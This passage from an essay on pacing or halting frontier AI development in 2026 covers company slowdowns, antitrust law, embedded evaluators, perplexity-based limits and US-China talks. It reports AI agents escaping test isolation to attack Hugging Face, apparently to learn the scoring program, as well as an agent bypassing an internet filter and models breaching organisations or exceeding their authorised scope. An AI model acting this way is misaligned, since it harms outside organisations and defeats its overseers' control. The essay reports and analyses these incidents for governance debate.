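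A halt might slow this erosion. Researchers usually test new methods on large numbers of chips, and a method that works in small models may fail in big ones, so restricting compute would also make it harder to find ways to use less of it, though how much harder is unknown. When asked whether smaller and more efficient models encouraged him, Tegmark compared them to nuclear weapons that fit in a suitcase. He also gave a reason not to rely on compute limits forever, which is that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so machines that do comparable work with much less hardware must be physically possible.

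### How many entrants matter at once

One counterargument is that very few newcomers reach the frontier. Getting there takes scarce chips, people who know how to keep tens of thousands of them working on one calculation, and capital on the scale of xAI's billion dollars a month. Musk was already among the richest people in the world, and DeepSeek had a hedge fund behind it. On this view, the parties to a halt might change from year to year but would stay few, and negotiators could add each serious entrant as it appeared.

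This is right about the frontier, and it is the best reason to think a halt is feasible at all. It also corrects the impression that a developer spends only what its final training run costs. At two dollars per chip-hour, the 29,000 chips in the example cost about $140 million for 100 days, but a developer also pays for failed runs, experiments, data and staff. DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million for V3 excluded its earlier research.

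But in an ordinary race, reaching the frontier stays expensive because the leaders keep spending more to advance it, whereas under a halt the prohibited level is fixed and the cost of reaching it falls. If that cost falls 3x a year, the $140 million becomes about $15 million after two years; at 16x a year, it becomes about half a million. Few parties can therefore afford a prohibited project when a halt begins, but their number grows for as long as it lasts. How fast it grows depends on the disputed rate of decline and on how tightly governments control chips. Enforcement of a halt lasting a year or two could probably focus on a handful of companies and the states that host them. A halt meant to last a decade would need either control over chips or a way to find projects much smaller than today's.

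At least at first, the leading companies could bring about most of a pause themselves. By July 2026, their leaders were coming to think that the pace of AI development might soon require a slowdown, but according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), none of them could risk slowing down alone.

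## The frontier companies' slowdowns of 2026

In 2026 two frontier companies slowed parts of their work, although no law or treaty required it. OpenAI paused some of its training after its AI agents attacked another company, and Anthropic postponed its next large training run. Their rivals carried on, so these episodes give some idea of how far a company will slow down alone. So far the slowdowns have lasted weeks at a time, and outsiders have had few ways to confirm them.

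### A weaker pledge and a request for brakes

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its safety commitments, and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This exception fits the race models, in which caution depends on the size of the lead. But the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the exception covers most situations in which a pause might matter.

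By June, Anthropic had also said it would slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses this as a pledge the company will never have to keep, because at least one rival will refuse. A player in an assurance game would make the same promise, but the promise has no effect until somebody can show that the others have slowed.

In July more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until no one could understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists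 of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, some of whom could stop a training run, unlike almost everyone who signed the 2023 letter.

The frontier lab employees' open letter calls for preparations but does not ask companies to slow down now, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI called for coordination to slow a "deadly race". Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, so a company that doubled its speed when it could have tripled it would count as pacing itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability, which a regulator could use more easily.

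### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed an accident. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and believed it had isolated them. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

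OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were the likely attackers until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. A company that loses track of its agents for a week cannot reliably certify to the other parties to any agreement what its systems are doing.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In this stage of training, a model already trained on a large body of text attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Other work continued, and on 3 September the company began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. That summer the company stopped external hacking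 evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

A broader pause followed in September. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

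It is unclear how long the September pause lasted. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, mention it in a single sentence of *People must remain in control of the future*, their OpenAI essay of 30 November. They describe it as a step taken "at a real competitive cost" and give no length or end date. On 22 November OpenAI had published a graph that included GPT-6.2 and a still stronger internal model, but it may have done the first stage of their training before September. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had postponed a product, but they could not tell from this whether it had stopped training or was only withholding the result.

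### The September call and the White House Accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also thought that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he urged every company to act as if the attack had been its own.

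Amodei distinguished pacing from halting and did not ask anyone to stop training. He said he had seen little sense in the pause proposed in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He now believed that an extra year or two, used for research on alignment (making a model's aims match its developers' intentions), could greatly reduce the danger. This partly answers the old objection that a pause would achieve nothing, but a year or two is much longer than the six months that every laboratory had declined.

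His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Second, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Proposes Limits on AI Intelligence to Ensure Human Control* quotes Altman's reply: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He promised to admit evaluators too. Musk posted "Dario is right". The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Google DeepMind as another supporter, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump as opponents. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but noted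 that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. These terms provide for supervision but do not limit the speed of AI development, and the Accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it. Meta and Nvidia signed even though their chiefs had doubted or opposed the call to slow down.

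Companies kept releasing new models throughout this period. Meta released the open-weight Muse Glimmer on 10 August, and xAI released Grok 4.6 two days later. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts commentary. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay.

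Anthropic was also speeding up. METR examined the company's internal data between 12 August and 29 October and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, and its estimate that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training, one in July, one in August–September and one in September–October. At least one run therefore finished around or after the date when Amodei asked the industry to slow down.

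### Why the companies cannot simply agree

The heads of four or five laboratories could in principle agree on a slower pace, but American antitrust law makes that dangerous. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. But they condemn the plainest kinds, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, without asking whether they were reasonable. A pact in which no company trains a better model before a certain date looks much like a limit on output. A violation can be a crime, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

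A safety motive is a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry could not overrule Congress by claiming that competition was unsafe. In 1969 the government sued America's main carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls under what they had presented as cooperation against smog. That case shows why courts distrust joint delay, though the AI companies would be delaying the hazard rather than a safety technology.

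The case for an antitrust exemption is that no company can get the benefit of a slower frontier by slowing down alone, and that fear of lawsuits may deter even useful discussions. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could model an exemption on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and protects companies that follow them from antitrust suits. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. European law is more flexible because it permits some agreements that restrict competition if consumers share the benefits. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing the least energy-efficient models.

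Opponents can reply that an exemption would let the leading companies decide together how fast their products improve. They would save on training, go on selling old models, and have a respectable reason to discuss plans that competitors normally keep secret. Joining would also be voluntary, so a company that preferred to race could use the others' restraint to catch up. A law that set the limit directly would avoid both problems, because companies bound by the same law do not need an agreement. An exemption would be useful mainly in an emergency, if the companies had to act before Congress could.

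Some coordination is already lawful. A company may decide on its own to slow down. Competitors may jointly lobby for regulation, even if it would restrict competition, which is one reason a petition to the government, like the July statement, is legally safer than a private pact. They may usually share safety research and develop testing standards, provided they do not use these to exclude rivals or agree on how much each will produce. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. *Antitrust-Compliant AI Industry Self-Regulation* (2021), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, discusses whether standards that AI engineers adopt as a profession could be judged under the more lenient rule of reason. *AI & Antitrust* (2021), by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, reviews proposals for cooperation and finds tensions with European competition law that careful design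 could reduce.

Public promises to slow down can still carry antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, of using a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. "We will slow down if you do" has a similar form, though its purpose is different. The president's signature on the Accord does not make an agreement lawful either. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that officials' informal approval of a scheme by oil companies did not give the companies immunity.

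### What embedded evaluators can see

Evaluators could let a company prove that it is restraining itself, though they do not restrain anyone themselves. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. In the lowest tier, evaluators study a narrow question and need permission to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval. METR, so far the only organisation in the top tier, has similar publication rights and much wider access.

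Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture from the evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company withholds architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and it fears leaks. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture details when the stakes justify it. The six evaluators must also not share what they learn with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

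Anthropic compares the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank supervisors answer to a regulator with legal powers, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also objects that there are too few people. Large banks have whole teams of rotating examiners, and he says that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, calls the step exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

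Redactions weakened the finding in METR's report of 5 November on the speed of Anthropic's progress. The report came from a separate project that had begun before the embedded evaluators arrived. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He argued that details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

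His argument is reasonable, and it reveals a difficulty for pacing. To judge whether a company is going too fast, an evaluator needs to know how it makes progress, and that information would also help its competitors. The evaluator can partly solve this by reading the evidence and publishing only a conclusion. The other companies must then trust the evaluator, and they will learn nothing about a rival that has not let an evaluator in.

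### Six weeks, 14 days, and 60 to 90 days

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He also described steps Anthropic had taken on its own, mainly concerning pretraining and recursive self-improvement. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which in its full form needs no human involvement.

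| | Delay in pretraining | Anthropic's waiting period | Waiting period proposed for law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What stops** | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Use of a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable | The same, when the new model is much more capable, at every American frontier company |
| **For how long** | At least six weeks, from November to January | 14 days | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
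| **What continues** | Research, sales and work on existing models | Safety and security work with the new model, and all work with older ones | Probably much the same |
| **Who could check** | Insiders and embedded evaluators | Insiders and embedded evaluators | Public agencies or licensed outsiders |

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January. It has also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones. The release pause was recent, since Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November.

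Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is modest compared with Anthropic's own acceleration. If the company is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, a year that included six weeks without any improvement would still average about 1.7 times that earlier rate (1.9 × 46/52). The real loss is probably smaller, because research and the later stages of training continued.

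Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Outsiders did not see the original start date and will not see pretraining begin. One piece of supporting evidence is the 26 October prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale, in which the company had already told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". False statements in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so, as Tech Trenches concedes, the company probably did postpone something. Investors therefore have a better guarantee of the delay than rival laboratories or governments do.

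The waiting periods work differently, and Amodei compares them to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. If a company must wait *W* days before using each new model to help build the next, a chain of models that each help build their successor can grow by at most 365/*W* models a year. That is 26 models with a 14-day wait, about 6 with a 60-day wait and 4 with a 90-day wait. While people still do much of the work and new models arrive months apart, a short wait changes little. Its effect grows as automation shortens the cycle. If AI could one day produce a successor in 10 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle to 24 days, and a 90-day wait to 100.

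Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training roughly one to two months apart. Anthropic's own 14-day wait fits easily into such gaps, so it would mostly matter later, if the gaps become shorter. The legal proposal's wait of 60 to 90 days would often be longer than the gaps, so it would probably slow the company already. Neither rule limits how much more capable each model can be than the last, and a company could respond to a long wait by making fewer, larger jumps in capability.

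Both also depend on distinguishing work that makes models safer from work that makes them more capable. An evaluator with access to internal systems could find out whether researchers had used a new model during its first 14 days, but would have more trouble determining what the work was for. Research that makes a model follow instructions better, for example, serves both purposes.

### OpenAI's limit on how far models may exceed people

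The essay by Altman and Brockman appeared a few hours after Amodei's. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," Altman wrote in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

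A limit has to be set on some scale, and OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A model assigns a probability *p* to each token in a text, given the tokens before it. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens, so a lower score means better prediction. The last column of the table converts the scores into the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token.

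| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | about 0.99 | 37% |
| **GPT-4** | about 0.91 | 40% |
| **Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics** | about 0.76 | 47% |
| **Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities** | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute threshold because it does not loosen as pretraining becomes more compute-efficient. A developer can also measure perplexity during pretraining and stop when a model reaches the limit.

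Comparing companies is much harder, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total −ln *p* of 200. If one company's software divides the file into 250 tokens and the other's divides it into 200, their models average 0.80 and 1.00 per token. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although neither model is better. Evaluators could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens.

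They would find it harder to correct for the choice of text. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which outsiders cannot use to test other models, and a company will score better if its training data resemble the test. A neutral body could keep a secret collection of text and test every company's models on it. The body would have to run the tests itself, because a company facing a limit would gain from reporting a worse score than its model achieved.

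Even a fair comparison of perplexity would leave out much of what makes models capable. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning before answering greatly increases a model's abilities without changing its perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set in 2023 could have allowed nearly all the progress between them. Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, and a tiny improvement near it may bring a large gain in ability.

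Perplexity also doesn't measure how far a model is from people. In 2022, language models were already better than humans at predicting the next token but far worse at most intellectual work. Someone would therefore have to decide separately which score counts as "too far beyond us". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki has named neither a first limit nor a date. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that Altman and Brockman do not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common scale, but he wants the law to decide, whereas OpenAI would rely on an agreement between laboratories, which would face the antitrust problem.

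### Regulatory capture, or too little restraint

Some critics believe the companies want regulation because it would protect them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. After Amodei's November essay, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, argued that laboratories with "armies of lawyers" would end up writing the rules and shutting others out. He added that Amodei had devoted pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would control it.

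Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied to Sacks that Clark and Amodei were sincere and that the dispute was philosophical, about the nature of the technology. But sincere people can also propose rules that happen to suit them. The content of the proposals is better evidence, though it is mixed. Audits and risk reports cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, but a waiting period for models that advance the frontier falls mainly on the leaders and gives followers time to catch up. Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws than the federal one and keep companies liable for harm even if they had complied with the federal law. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite on both.

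Other critics think that pacing is far too little to ask. Mowshowitz argues that when Anthropic races to the frontier to set a good example there, it also encourages others to race. He doubts that risk reports and tests would constrain a company determined to get around them, and finds that the laboratories have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, goes further and says that Anthropic's mere existence makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI.

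Amodei answers that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they could not. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain why he believes powerful AI can be built safely, or how he would find out that he was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The answer would show whether verification could in principle meet Amodei's objection, since inspections can address concerns about other countries' conduct but not opposition to a pause itself.

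Amodei and Mowshowitz also disagree about how much time America has. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which leaves room to wait 60 to 90 days but not the year or two he would like to gain. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger and that the United States has other ways to slow China down.

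## The talks between the United States and China

How long American companies can hold back depends largely on what Chinese companies do. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in May 2024. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to keep talking and to warn each other of accidents, but no published text commits either government to slow down or admit inspectors.

### From Geneva to Washington

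The first meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and China Daily reported that both sides called it "constructive". According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, technology officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, whereas the foreign ministry led China's. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Washington wanted to manage specific AI risks, while Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate.

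*China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI* (Peng, 2024) reports that the two governments agreed that August to hold a second round "at an appropriate time". The second round did not take place while Joe Biden was president. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but Malay Mail (2026) notes that little further cooperation followed. Neither side gave up much by agreeing, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine make that decision.

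Contact resumed after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), though the White House did not confirm it at the time. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected meetings within four to eight weeks, aimed at keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors. In July, Quartz reported that the governments had not yet settled who would attend or what they would discuss, and that Beijing wanted technical rather than political talks.

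The delegations met alongside trade consultations on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). This was 28 months after the Geneva talks. Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

### Two texts for one agreement

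After the visit, each government published its own list of results. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American clause on AI, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese clause.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
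| **Purpose** | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel between the governments** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| **What counts as an incident** | Not defined | Not defined |

The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", so the American title does not mean that the talks are about AI far beyond the best humans. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept its own. The difference is harmless while the two sides are only promising to talk, but if they agreed to ban something, using different terms in the two texts would let each side decide for itself what the ban covered.

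A bigger gap is that "incident" is undefined. Paul Triolo, the critic of American chip policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. He said that before the channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government has no reason to report its own attack, but it has an obvious reason to report an accident that the other government might mistake for one.

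Another difficulty is that tracing an attack can take days. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and during that time an American official with a direct line to Beijing would have had no reliable information to pass on.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

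### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent described the next stage of the talks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

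Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Most public information about their understanding on AI comes from remarks American officials made afterwards.

| Understanding | Who reported it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The governments will hold a dialogue and set up an incident channel | Both governments | Written statements, September |
| They will compare methods of testing models before release | Bessent | Prepared speech, 10 November |
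| They should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control | China | Written account of Xi's remarks, 19 November |
| Humans will always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent | Television interview, 20 November |
| They will set up "joint guardrails" | Trump | Press conference, 20 November |

No written statement released after the talks included the military understanding, according to VOA. The Chinese account says that AI must stay under human control but does not mention limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. On the same day Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration covering nuclear risks, so the leaders could have put a military AI rule in writing.

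Bessent's wording also leaves unclear which decisions the rule covers. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in the interview he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". If the rule covers any decision, a person would have to approve each target that a drone selects. If it covers only major actions, a general could satisfy it by ordering an offensive and then letting machines choose every target. The second reading fits American plans better, since the Pentagon had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

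Trump's "joint guardrails" are even vaguer. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls them a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but KJZZ found no details of their content or of when the two countries would negotiate them. In an interview quoted in Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026), Trump said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He ruled out any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and a rule against training the next generation of models would very probably do that.

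It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Neither government seems to have announced a session on AI by 3 December, although a working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The summit may have served as the November round, or officials may have postponed the meeting or held it without announcing it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days, at the G20 summit in Miami.

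### Beijing's suspicions

Chinese leaders have warned about AI more strongly than Trump has. In June 2026 Xi spoke of the danger of a "loss of control", and a month later he called on countries to cooperate to keep AI under human control. Yet his government rejects calls to slow down. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment says in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that the government sees these calls as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance".

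Amodei wrote in his September essay that the United States and its partners should work "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". China's foreign ministry replied within days that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI. A Chinese official who reads the essay can reasonably conclude that the proposed slowdown is meant to leave China behind, because Amodei says the lead should grow during it.

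American export controls make this reading easier to believe. Washington has kept ASML from selling China its most advanced lithography machines, and the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy under licence is the second-tier H200. Chinese companies had also been renting time in other countries' data centres on advanced chips that they could not import. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting this remote access. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

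A halt that relied on compute would require China to tell inspectors how many chips it has and where they are. That information would also show American officials which export controls were failing, including any that smugglers had evaded. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends keeping talks on export controls separate from talks on AI risk. That separation is workable while the risk talks are about how to test a model, but it would be hard to maintain once they turned to how many chips are in a building.

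Chinese state media present the controls as part of a wider campaign. People's Daily Online (2026) accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and erecting barriers to cooperation. A Global Times commentary quoted by Asia Times described a contest in which "knocking China out" had become less feasible. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, was more measured in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), saying that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage the risks jointly while the United States keeps its advantage.

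Beijing also doubts that Washington controls its companies. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that the Chinese side had asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. The question is fair, given that summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The White House Accord is voluntary, so China could not rely on an American promise to restrain frontier companies unless that restraint were required by law.

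### Washington's suspicions

American officials mostly describe the danger of AI as coming second to China. In June 2026 Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). He repeated after Shenzhen that America "must stay ahead".

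Like Hunter Ash's fear of a secret rival, this is a reason to want strict inspection, which Bessent's government has not asked for.

People disagree about how far the United States is ahead. Trump claimed in September that the lead was a year or more, and Amodei estimated 6 to 12 months. Bessent thinks that China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment adds, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that money matters too, since in May investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and the leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion. But a country that can copy its rival's models does not need equal resources. In April the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. American companies do this too, as xAI did with OpenAI's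 models, so the accusation is better evidence of how quickly a lead can shrink than of Chinese intentions.

Bessent also blamed Chinese models for "any SI-based attack that you see" and argued that American laboratories must stay at the frontier to defend against them. Chinese models cannot be to blame for every such attack, because OpenAI's agents carried out the best-documented attack of the year.

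People who doubt that China would comply with an agreement point to its record. In 2015 Xi promised Barack Obama that China would not hack companies for commercial secrets, and within about three years American officials accused it of breaking that promise. In 2026 China was on course to buy the soybeans it had pledged to, but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. Both sides know about that shortfall because shipments are easy to count. A secret training run would be much harder to detect, and an American negotiator has little reason to expect China to behave better when it is less likely to be caught.

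### Pressure at home

Trump called warnings of an AI threat a "sick conspiracy" in September and wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that if Congress rushed safeguards into law, America would "lose the race to China". Republican Senator Ted Cruz said that if there had to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. All three were replying to Americans who wanted rules for American companies. They treated China's conduct as fixed, although Bessent was about to discuss it with Chinese officials.

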